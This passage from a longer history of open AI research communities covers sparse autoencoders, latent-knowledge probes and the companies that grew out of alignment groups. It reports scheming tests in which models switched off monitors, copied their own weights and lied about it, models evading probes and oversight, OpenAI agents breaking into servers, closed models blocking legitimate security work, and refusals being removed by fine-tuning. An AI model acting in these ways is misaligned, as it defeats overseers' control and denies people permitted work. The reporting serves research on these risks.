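Interpretability researchers have a more basic difficulty than testers, because they don't know what to measure. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated why single neurons are poor units of explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from Anthropic. One possible reason is that a network represents more features, such as "this text is in French", than it has neurons. If each feature is a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers rather than a single neuron, the directions can overlap, which lets the network represent many more features.

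A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover those directions. It takes a list of the model's internal numbers, a, and the encoder turns it into a longer list f, which gives the strength of each feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the features:

f = ReLU(W_e a + b_e)

â = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and the constants b. The aim is to make this quantity small:

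Loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second term penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* points out that when there are more features than internal numbers, many combinations of features would produce the same list. The penalty selects one of them on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time.

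Suppose the model has just two internal numbers, a = (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features. Their directions in the decoder are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's rows are (1, −1), (−1.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and all the constants are zero. Then

W_e a = (3 − 4, −4.5 + 4, 1.8 + 3.2) = (−1, −0.5, 5)

f = (0, 0, 5)

â = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

The result is exact, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The features (3, 4, 0) would rebuild the list equally well, but the loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Training therefore favours the answer with one active feature.

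Researchers usually want this, but not always. If the direction (1, 0) stood for "French" and (0, 1) for "law", then (0.6, 0.8) would stand for something like "French law". The penalty is lower for this combined feature even if the model works with French and law separately.

### From Conjecture's toy data to GPT-4

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried the method at Conjecture and described it in a December 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so that they could check the answers. To some people's surprise, a very simple autoencoder with the penalty above recovered the features.

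Conjecture's sparse coding method worked much less well on real language models than on artificial data, though a later update was more promising for a tiny language model. Conjecture kept its code private, so outsiders rewrote it and published their version. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports that they got the same results on artificial data. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also repeated the experiment. Keeping the code private made others repeat some work, but it did not hold the idea back for long, because Conjecture's report explained the method.

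In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Lee Sharkey and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which EleutherAI lists among its papers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the open Pythia models and found features that were, by automated measures, easier to interpret than directions found with other methods. They also changed the features to test whether they affected the model's behaviour. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary", they could narrow down which features were responsible for the answer more precisely than earlier methods had allowed.

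Anthropic published a similar result at about the same time using a very small model of its own, so the discovery did not require open weights. But open weights allowed a loose group of researchers without a large laboratory to make it too, using models that other people could download.

OpenAI then applied the method at a scale that no volunteers could match, in a project led by Leo Gao, who had moved there from EleutherAI. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) addresses two practical problems. The penalty is hard to balance against the error, and many features in large autoencoders "die", meaning that they never become active again. The paper's design, usually called TopK, drops the penalty and instead keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets all others to zero, so the researcher chooses directly how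 many are active. The largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was built for GPT-4, which only OpenAI could have done because only it had the model's weights.

A sparse autoencoder identifies its features only by number, so someone has to work out what each one means. At a minute per feature, a person would need about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to label an autoencoder with 131,000 features. OpenAI had already used language models to explain the neurons of another model. EleutherAI built an open version of this method for sparse autoencoders, according to Longterm Wiki's *open-source automated interpretability*. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short explanation. The program then scores the explanation, for instance by having a model use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. A label such as "legal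 French" scores badly if the feature also responds to recipes.

By January 2025 the boundary between companies and communities had blurred. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published that month from Apollo Research, lists unsolved questions compiled by researchers from EleutherAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, FAR.AI and several universities.

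### Features that change with the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) at EleutherAI tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and text find the same features when their random starting weights differ. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared when they changed the starting weights. They found the same problem in three language models and with several autoencoder designs, and the newer TopK design was less consistent than the older design with a sparsity penalty. Many people had hoped that sparse autoencoders would find the features a model really uses, in which case different starting weights should lead to roughly the same features.

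Paulo and Belrose concluded that the autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity but not a complete list of what the model uses. If a company looks for a feature that represents deception and finds none, that is only weak evidence that the model is honest, because training the autoencoder again from a different random start might have revealed one.

A second criticism concerns the automated scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard quality measures were much the same for trained models and models with random weights. Because a random model has learned nothing, high scores alone can't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The autoencoder may mostly be finding patterns already in the text.

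A third criticism is that simpler tools often work better. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, trained on labelled examples to detect one property, such as harmful intent. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that probes did better on practical tasks, according to Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability*. This is not very surprising, because a probe can be trained for a specific property when researchers know what to look for and have examples, whereas an autoencoder has to separate everything those numbers represent at once and loses some information.

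Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. This is sensible advice, since discovering something unexpected is closer to what alignment researchers need, but it gives up on using the features as reliable controls. It also leaves unsolved the problem that a feature found in one training run may disappear in another with a different random start, which makes discoveries hard to trust.

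In 2026 several papers addressed that problem directly. Kurochkin and Gavrilov (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the model's activity. The unstable ones differed from run to run but seemed to cover the same regions, divided differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that the usual design can be expected to produce unstable features and proposes small changes that reduce both the instability and the error.

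These replies make the 30% figure less alarming. They also suggest that researchers should routinely report stability, because reconstruction error, the usual measure of success, can mislead. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that when computing power was limited, this error could appear to have settled while the features of two runs were hardly more alike than random directions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that two autoencoders may behave alike without having the same features.

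EleutherAI's own researchers published the result about random starts, although it weakened a method that their institute had helped to develop. A company could have done the experiment, and companies also report disappointing results, as DeepMind's decision shows. But anyone can repeat such work on open models, because it requires only the weights and some text. In November 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* examined autoencoders that EleutherAI had published for the two smallest Pythia models. EleutherAI had trained most of them on 8.2 billion tokens of the Pile. For comparison, the researchers trained some of their own on about 200 million tokens, a fortieth as many, which a student could manage. Even EleutherAI's documentation was incomplete, and one of its releases stated neither the amount of training data nor a licence.

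### Alice, Bob and what a model knows

Probes are also the main tool for eliciting latent knowledge, the subject that most excited Purohit when the institute began. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem in 2021. It is difficult to study because people can't tell whether a method has worked on questions they can't answer themselves.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, got round this by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 14 = 47, which Alice rejects. In the geography questions, Bob takes the largest city in a region to be its capital. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, six of them from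 Pythia, on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

The test ran as follows.

1. The researchers gave a model easy questions with Alice's name and recorded its internal numbers.
2. They trained a linear probe to tell from those numbers whether a statement was true.
3. They gave the model hard questions with Bob's name and applied the same probe, without training it further.

Because Alice is always right, a probe trained on her questions might learn to detect either what is true or what the model is about to output. When the model gives a false answer for Bob, a probe that detects truth will contradict that answer.

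The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection 1. For hard questions, they took 0.87 as the best possible result, from a probe trained on Alice's correct answers, and 0.53 as the worst, from one trained on Bob's. The best method reached 0.79 with Bob, so the share of the gap it recovered was

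(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75% on the unrounded figures. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%. The models had evidently kept a record of the right answer while giving the wrong one.

Results varied widely around this average. The same method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about whether a review was positive, but only 40% on school science. Probes in the model's middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched whatever the model was going to say. Methods that need no labelled answers did worse, recovering about 54%. Their results fell to 15% and 36% when the researchers trained them on all the questions, even though their supposed advantage is that they can learn from questions nobody can answer.

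Mallen and colleagues also tried a more modest approach that only raises an alarm. They recorded the outputs of the probes in every layer for Alice's easy questions, and computed the average μ and the matrix Σ, which describes how the outputs vary together. For a new question with outputs x, they then measured how unusual it was:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

A large d means that the model's internal state differs from its state when it answered truthfully. The detector used d to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, although it had been given no examples of Bob. It can't supply the right answer, but it can help an overseer know when to distrust a model, which is very useful.

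Still, Bob is an easy test for the probes. His mistakes follow simple rules, the models had learned to give the right answers under Alice's name, and their training did not reward hiding the truth from a probe. A system that had learned to deceive its overseers might represent the truth less clearly. The probes already performed somewhat worse when the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small added set.

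In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, then tried to find the word. Sparse autoencoders worked, and so did reading off which words were most likely at the model's middle layers. But methods that relied only on prompting the model worked as well, so this test did not show that looking inside the model was necessary.

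The researchers needed the models' weights for these experiments because they had to retrain the models and read their internal activations. They did not need training data or intermediate checkpoints, and two of the eight models in the quirky experiments, Llama 2 and Mistral, were released without them. A company could have done the same work, and at about the same time Anthropic trained deceptive "sleeper agent" models and used probes to detect them. Other researchers could reuse the test from the open experiments, and *MechELK* was still using the quirky models as a benchmark in May 2026.

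Companies have put simple probes into the safety systems of their best models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026. These probes check for misuse by customers, but they do not address the harder case of a model that learns to evade them during training.

### Community research in 2026

A model can apparently pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on them, and the second model acquired the same preference. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way, even when the text looked innocent. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when both models came from the same original, which would limit the danger, since a developer could avoid training its model on text from closely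 related ones.

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. However, EleutherAI reports in its *Research Notes* that preferences still passed between models that differed in random starting weights, training text, the order of that text, size and design. Some models were good at passing on a preference, and others were good at picking one up.

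If EleutherAI is right, a developer can't protect itself by choosing an unrelated model as its source. An effect could depend on the method of fine-tuning and still cross from one family of models to another, so the finding doesn't settle the argument about LoRA. Companies could study this too, but outsiders need models whose training they know in detail to tell which difference between two models mattered.

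Other researchers are trying to replace lists of numbered features with sentences. A natural language autoencoder takes a model's internal numbers, describes in plain English what they represent, and tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. Its training begins with guesses written by Anthropic's model Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested the effect of absurd guesses, using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder trained on them rebuilt the numbers nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Being able to rebuild the numbers from a fluent explanation therefore does not make the explanation more trustworthy than a numbered feature, though readers will probably find it more persuasive.

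Three participants in EleutherAI's second summer programme worked on the same question in 2026. They checked whether starting the autoencoder from a different random seed, or paraphrasing or editing the text, changes the descriptions. Paulo and Belrose had earlier done similar work on sparse autoencoders.

Volunteers also still label the parts of open models. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up these parts and suggest what they do, released a common engine for interpretability experiments in August 2026. In November it added 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

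## Later communities that became companies, 2022–2026

By 2022 alignment research had several places where strangers could start a project together, and some of those projects became organisations with paid staff and investors. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, has a co-founder who came through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Groups that had begun by fine-tuning or designing open models also became companies. The two kinds of company raised comparable sums but could release different things for free.

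### How strangers end up founding an organisation

MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers. Applicants go through several rounds of selection, some set by individual mentors. Fellows spend ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley or London on a project under a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or a non-profit such as Redwood Research. For early 2027, MATS offered housing, meals, $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical work. Many fellows stay on afterwards, and 75 of the 98 in one 2025 programme continued for another six months.

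That is long enough for a project to outgrow the programme and for people to find out whether they can work together. MATS reported in 2025 that 10% of the alumni who finished before that year had co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that was still active, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Leap Labs. It had trained a little over 450 people by then, or roughly 350 without the 98 in the latest programme, so 10% is about 35 founders at most. The number of organisations must be smaller, since people usually found them in groups.

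It is harder to say how many of these would exist without MATS. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" otherwise. He is in a good position to know, but Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the programme, has written that it accepts only about 15% of applicants and that many of those rejected are very capable. The people it accepts might well have started organisations anyway. MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of its data, warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer and that their views on what MATS did for them are only opinions.

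A shortage of jobs may also push people towards founding organisations. According to MATS, only 6% of the scholars in a 2024 extension were working at technical safety organisations some months later, while 33% were doing independent research and 17% had not found work. Starting an organisation is one way for independent researchers to get a salary. MATS has since begun to train founders. Its autumn 2026 programme had a track for them, and a new residency supports researchers for six to 24 months.

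AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, is cheaper and less structured. People propose projects, the organisers screen them, and applicants choose which to join. The teams work online for about three months, mostly part-time and without pay. This is much closer to how EleutherAI's projects formed, except that a camp has an end date. AI Standards Lab, which drafts material for technical standards on AI, began as a camp project. The camp nearly closed in early 2024 for lack of money.

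Anyone can read the Alignment Forum without applying, and its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can comment. A researcher posts an unfinished idea, strangers criticise it or repeat the experiment, and a few start writing to one another. Outsiders had reproduced Conjecture's sparse autoencoder results this way. In mid-2023 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others used the forums to set out a plan for studying how structure forms in a network during training. By October they had founded Timaeus to carry it out. Timaeus is also on MATS's list of alumni start-ups, so adding the forum's successes to MATS's would count it twice.

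### Apollo Research

Hobbhahn announced Apollo in May 2023, a month after he and Lawrence Chan had argued for deciding case by case which findings to publish. The founding team in London included Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, as well as Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer. Beren Millidge took part briefly and left for another opportunity.

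Apollo began without a legal entity of its own. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, handled its money and contracts through fiscal sponsorship, which lets a new group start work without first setting up a charity. Open Philanthropy provided about $1.5 million in initial funding. Apollo has since become a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investment and pay dividends but whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. This form allows the directors to put safety first but does little to force them to, because in practice only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose.

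Apollo began with two subjects, interpretability and the testing of models for deception. Its best-known tests, published in December 2024, looked for what it calls scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its overseers don't share. They worked roughly like this:

1. The testers give the model a task and, usually, tell it to pursue one goal above all.
2. While reading through files for the task, the model comes across a memo. The memo might say that its developers will replace it with another model, or that a monitoring program stands in the way of the goal.
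3. The testers record whether it switches off the monitor, or copies what it takes to be its own weights to another machine.
4. In some tests they then ask the model what happened, to see whether it admits it.

Five of the six models tried at least one such scheme, though in some tests only occasionally. The situations were contrived, and a model told to pursue a goal at any cost is partly following instructions. But the tests showed that these models could work out that deception would serve a goal and then act on it, which many people had doubted.

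Only one of the six, Meta's Llama 3.1, had public weights. Apollo could run tests like these through an ordinary interface, so the work depended little on open models. A later study needed more access than either an interface or a download would have given. In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI reported that training OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions cut the rate of such actions from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. Apollo could read the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers. The main reason to doubt the result is that after the training the model more often remarked in this reasoning that it was probably being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from its awareness of the tests.

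Apollo still publishes its own papers, but much of its work is now testing models before release, under agreements with their developers. The results usually appear in a document that the developer writes and releases with the model, so the developer has a say in when they are published and in how much detail. Apollo also has reason to keep some tests private, since a model may recognise a test that was in its training data. These restrictions make the findings harder for outsiders to check than EleutherAI's experiments on Pythia were.

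The interpretability half of the company left. In 2025 Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq moved to Goodfire.

### Goodfire

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in San Francisco in 2024, also as a public benefit corporation. Ho and Balsam had previously built a recruitment company, and McGrath had helped start the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, so Goodfire is not strictly a spin-out. It depends on the alignment communities for its methods and many of its staff, and its researchers have mentored MATS fellows.

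Investors have been far more generous to it than to any independent group in interpretability:

| Date | Lead investor | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Lightspeed Venture Partners | $7 million |
| April 2025 | Menlo Ventures | $50 million |
| February 2026 | B Capital | $150 million |

Anthropic joined the company's second funding round, reportedly with $1 million, and the last round valued the company at $1.25 billion. The rounds raised $207 million in total, nearly 80 times the four-year grant that EleutherAI received for interpretability.

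Goodfire's first product, Ember, let customers alter the behaviour of open-weight models such as Llama through the features of a sparse autoencoder. If a is the list of numbers inside the model at some point and d is the direction that stands for a feature, the software replaces a with

a′ = a + αd

where α sets how strongly to push. With a = (3, 4), d = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2, the new list is (4.2, 5.6), and the rest of the model carries on as if the feature had been more active. A negative α suppresses it. The customer picks a feature by its label and never has to write a prompt or retrain anything. The method has the weaknesses of the features themselves, which change from one training run to another and may carry misleading labels.

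The company has since put more effort into detection and scientific models. It built a filter for the Japanese firm Rakuten that detects personal information in messages by reading a model's internal activity, and it has studied Evo 2, a DNA model made by the Arc Institute. These uses are sensible, especially in biology, where a model may have learned a regularity that no scientist knows, so no prompt would bring it out.

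Goodfire has also used interpretability during training, which alignment researchers have debated. If a probe detects when a model is making something up, and training rewards the model when the probe doesn't fire, the model may learn to stop making things up. It may also learn to make things up in ways the probe can't detect, leaving the developer with neither an honest model nor a means of checking its honesty. To reduce this risk, Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which the training cannot alter. This blocks the most direct way to evade the probe. The trained model can still learn wording that the probe doesn't flag when the frozen copy processes it, so relying on the same probe afterwards as proof that the training worked would be risky.

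After its first funding round, Goodfire published sparse autoencoders for two Llama models and later for DeepSeek's R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that few academic groups could have afforded to study in this way. It still publishes papers, some with code, but keeps private the software it sells and whatever it learns about customers' own models. So far, the funding seems to have led Goodfire to publish more research than it has withheld, though the need to justify a billion-dollar valuation will put it under growing pressure to reserve its best methods for paying customers.

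### Nous Research

The open-model communities had a simpler product to sell, because their members had already made models that people wanted. SynthLabs and the medical company Sophont came from EleutherAI's circle. Nous Research developed alongside EleutherAI, on Discord and Twitter, among people who fine-tuned other developers' models. Its founders are Jeffrey Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Shivani Mitra and a programmer known as Teknium.

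Nous Research's volunteers released their first well-known model, Nous-Hermes, in June 2023. They fine-tuned Llama 13B on about 300,000 instructions and answers, most of them written by GPT-4, using chips lent by Redmond AI, which had also helped OpenAssistant. OpenAssistant had needed more than 13,500 people to produce its conversations, but a model could write the same number in days. This is a large part of why hobbyists could suddenly compete, although a model trained on another model's writing picks up its mistakes and habits.

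Quesnelle and Bowen Peng also did original research. They worked with Honglu Fan of EleutherAI on YaRN, a method for making a model handle texts much longer than those it was trained on. YaRN adjusts the rotary embeddings that GPT-J had helped to popularise. In a text longer than any in training, the last words reach angles that did not occur in training. YaRN slows some of the rotations to keep the angles within the trained range, and leaves the fastest ones unchanged because the model uses them to locate nearby words.

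Nous raised $5.2 million in January 2024 from investors led by Distributed Global and OSS Capital. In April 2025 Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, invested $50 million, reportedly on terms that valued the company's future tokens at $1 billion. A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Crypto investors were interested because Nous wanted to train models on computers owned by many people and keep the accounts on a blockchain.

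EleutherAI had ruled this out in its early FAQ, first of all because home connections are too slow. In ordinary training every machine has to share its full set of adjustments at each step. For a model with 15 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 30 gigabytes, and over a connection of 100 megabits a second a single transfer would take

(30 × 10⁹ × 8) / (100 × 10⁶) = 2,400 seconds

or 40 minutes, for one of perhaps 100,000 steps. Nous's method lets each machine keep its own running total of adjustments and send only the parts that are changing fastest. The rest stays behind until it has grown large enough to matter. In an early test with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, Nous reported that this cut the traffic by a factor of 857. At that rate the 40 minutes would shrink to about three seconds.

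In December 2024 Nous used the method to train a 15-billion-parameter model over the internet. The chips were not in home computers but belonged to Oracle, Lambda and other companies with data centres. The run addressed EleutherAI's objection about speed. Because only a few invited companies took part, it couldn't test the other two objections, which were the lack of volunteers and the risk of sabotage.

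Nous has not become more secretive about its models since taking investment. It has kept releasing the weights of the Hermes series, and has published training data for Hermes 3, the code for its distributed training, and a long report on how it made Hermes 4. Its hosted services are ordinary commercial products. The largest Hermes models are still built on Meta's weights, and nobody outside Meta has the data used to train those, so these models are only open-weight.

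Nous tries to make its models follow the user's instructions with as few refusals as possible, and treats a low refusal rate as a selling point. It considers this a form of alignment because the model does what its user wants. The concern for people worried about misuse is that a funded company now routinely reduces refusals in open models, which hobbyists used to do in their spare time.

### RWKV and Featherless AI

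RWKV began with one programmer, Bo Peng, who wanted a language model that did not slow down on long texts. A transformer compares each new word with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. RWKV instead keeps a fixed-size summary S of everything so far and updates it with each word. In simplified form,

S_t = w S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = r_t S_t

The first line multiplies the old summary by a factor w and adds the new word's information, which is made up of two lists of numbers, k and v. The second uses a third list, r, to extract what is relevant to the current word. The work per word stays the same however long the text is, but older information fades. If w is 0.99, a word 100 words back counts for 37% of its original weight, and one 1,000 words back for about 0.004%. Real RWKV models use many different values of w, and later versions set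 them according to the text, which helps a good deal.

Volunteers gathered around the RWKV project on Discord. Stability AI and EleutherAI contributed computing power, and the models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, were trained on the Pile. The 2023 paper that introduced RWKV has about 30 authors, including Stella Biderman and Eric Alcaide, who had started EleutherAI's replication of AlphaFold2. In September 2023 the project joined the Linux Foundation, so that no single company controls its name or code.

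Eugene Cheah, one of the project's organisers, went on to lead Featherless AI, first called Recursal AI. The company makes money by running other people's open models. Subscribers choose from thousands of models on Hugging Face, and Featherless loads them on demand, so users do not need their own graphics processors. Its backers include Airbus Ventures. Cheaper models lower the company's costs, which gives it a commercial reason to keep funding RWKV research.

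Its most interesting result is a way of making such models without pretraining. The researchers take a finished transformer, replace its attention with an RWKV-like part, and train the new part to imitate the old one. In 2025 they reported that 350 to 700 million tokens were enough, and that converting a 72-billion-parameter model cost less than $2,000. They published the method, the code and the converted weights. The original models came from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and had cost vastly more to pretrain, so the method makes open research cheap only while others keep releasing large models.

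The arrangement separates the open project from the business better than most. RWKV's architecture and main models remain free under the Linux Foundation, while Featherless keeps its system for quickly loading thousands of models private. The volunteers would still have all their work if the company failed, though they would lose their main employer.

### Zyphra

Millidge, formerly of Conjecture, co-founded Zyphra with Krithik Puthalath, Tomás Figliolia and Danny Martinelli. Quentin Anthony, a long-standing EleutherAI researcher and a co-author of the RWKV paper, leads its model training. The San Francisco company describes its goal as open superintelligence, whereas Connor Leahy, who was Millidge's chief executive at Conjecture, now campaigns to make superintelligence illegal.

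Zyphra's first notable model, Zamba, descends from a line of work that had worried people at Conjecture. Research on induction heads led to the H3 design, and two researchers developed that line of work into Mamba, another network that carries a running summary. Zamba consists mostly of Mamba layers, with an attention block applied after every six of them. This block uses the same weights each time, so it adds few parameters, and it can look up exact details that the summary has lost. An interpretability finding thus contributed to commercial models, as critics of publication had feared, although indirectly and with modest effects.

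Zyphra published a lot at first. It released Zamba in 2024 with its weights and all its training checkpoints, and also released Zyda, a cleaned dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens drawn from existing open datasets. By late 2025 investors had valued the firm at $1 billion. That November it released the weights of ZAYA1 under a permissive licence, with a technical report, but not everything outsiders would need to reproduce the model from the data up. AMD and IBM had built the cluster that trained ZAYA1, and AMD used the model to advertise that its chips could handle such training as well as Nvidia's. CoreWeave had wanted similar publicity from EleutherAI in 2021, on a smaller scale.

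All of these firms kept releasing work once they had money. Those that make models had good reason to, since free weights are their advertising and users would quickly notice if they stopped. Firms first leave out the less visible parts, which are the training data, checkpoints and failed runs. These made Pythia useful to alignment researchers, but they bring in few customers.

### Hugging Face and BigScience

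Hugging Face hosts nearly all the open models, datasets and autoencoders that these groups have published. Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded the company in 2016 to build a chatbot for teenagers. It became the field's repository after they gave away software for running language models.

It also organised the collaboration that did what EleutherAI had set out to do. BigScience ran from May 2021 to mid-2022 and involved more than 1,000 researchers, EleutherAI members among them. French public bodies gave it time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. There it trained BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. By the usual rule of thumb that took

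6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³

operations, almost a quarter more than GPT-3 and about seven times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. The run lasted nearly four months on 384 A100 chips, against EleutherAI's 96. A volunteer community could evidently build a model of GPT-3's size, provided that a government lent the computer and a company paid people to organise it.

BigScience released BLOOM's weights in July 2022 under a licence that anyone could accept but that forbade certain uses, such as spreading falsehoods to harm people. BigScience could not monitor how people used the model, so the licence served mainly to state what the project's members would not condone. Some of the training text was available only on request. The model was weaker in English than its size suggested, partly because so much of its training was on other languages.

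### Nvidia's agreement to buy the host

A 2023 funding round led by Salesforce Ventures valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion. In 2025 the company turned down $500 million from Nvidia because, according to Fortune, it didn't want a single dominant investor. On 3 September 2026 it agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia.

Nvidia gave the price as $12,930,300,000, a figure evidently chosen for fun, since the hugging-face emoji is number 129,303 in the Unicode standard. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that about $11.9 billion would go to investors, and up to about $1 billion in shares to employees who stay. Estrada (2026) calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Nvidia was buying the company for its platform rather than its revenue. More than 18 million people find and share models there, and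 most of those models run on chips that Nvidia sells.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every developer's models and that users could choose any cloud and any make of chip, not just Nvidia's. He said that Delangue had approached him. According to DW, Delangue said that the founders and the entire team would remain.

These promises cover access, which is easiest to check and probably least likely to change. A company that owns the main catalogue of models can favour its own products without shutting anyone out, through the site's recommendations, chip support and hosting prices. It also decides what to take down, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan. And the promises bind Nvidia only as long as it wants to keep them. Huang, who had made them, resigned soon afterwards, in November. On the 17th the board was still saying that it did not intend to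 bring him back, but NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026) reports that it did so within a week.

American competition officials have similar concerns. By late October the Justice Department had asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the site to harm rivals, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The inquiry may not lead to any action. The officials had also looked into Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps to run supercomputers. Nvidia had promised continued access in that case too.

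On 12 November, the day he responded to Huang's departure, Delangue wrote that Hugging Face would fight for open-source AI "harder than ever", according to Pragya's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* The agreement has not yet changed what the site publishes or who may use it. At the start of December 2026, the sale was still pending, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

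## Safeguards for models that anyone can download and change, 2024–2026

Copies of GPT-4chan stayed in circulation after Hugging Face took the model down, and a model's own developer can't recall downloaded copies either.

A company that hosts its own model has much more control, because every request passes through its machines. It can read requests, refuse some of them, close an account, correct the model for everyone at once, or withdraw it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

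A downloaded model can run entirely on the user's own machine. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the developer then cannot see how people use the model, notice patterns of abuse or trace an incident to a particular user. If the developer publishes a corrected version, it reaches only those who choose to install it. Users can also strip out any markers that label text or pictures as AI-generated. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of large models, so it is unlikely to be biased against open release.

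Hosting gives only partial protection, because people keep finding prompts that get round a hosted model's safeguards. The safeguards can also block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, closed models such as Claude Opus blocked Hugging Face's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. But a company that hosts a model can correct a mistake after discovering it.

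### Why refusals don't last

Most of the information in a language model comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains it, among other things, to refuse certain requests, which changes the model's outputs far more than the information it holds. Anyone with the weights can weaken the refusals by training the model further on different examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens them by accident. One person can also publish an altered copy for many others to use, as Yannic Kilcher did with his version of GPT-J.

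Some researchers have tried "unlearning", further training meant to remove the knowledge itself. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest related methods, trains a model to scramble its own internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. But in earlier studies, a few hundred steps of further training, often fewer, undid such safeguards, which suggests that much of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

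### Filtering the text before pretraining

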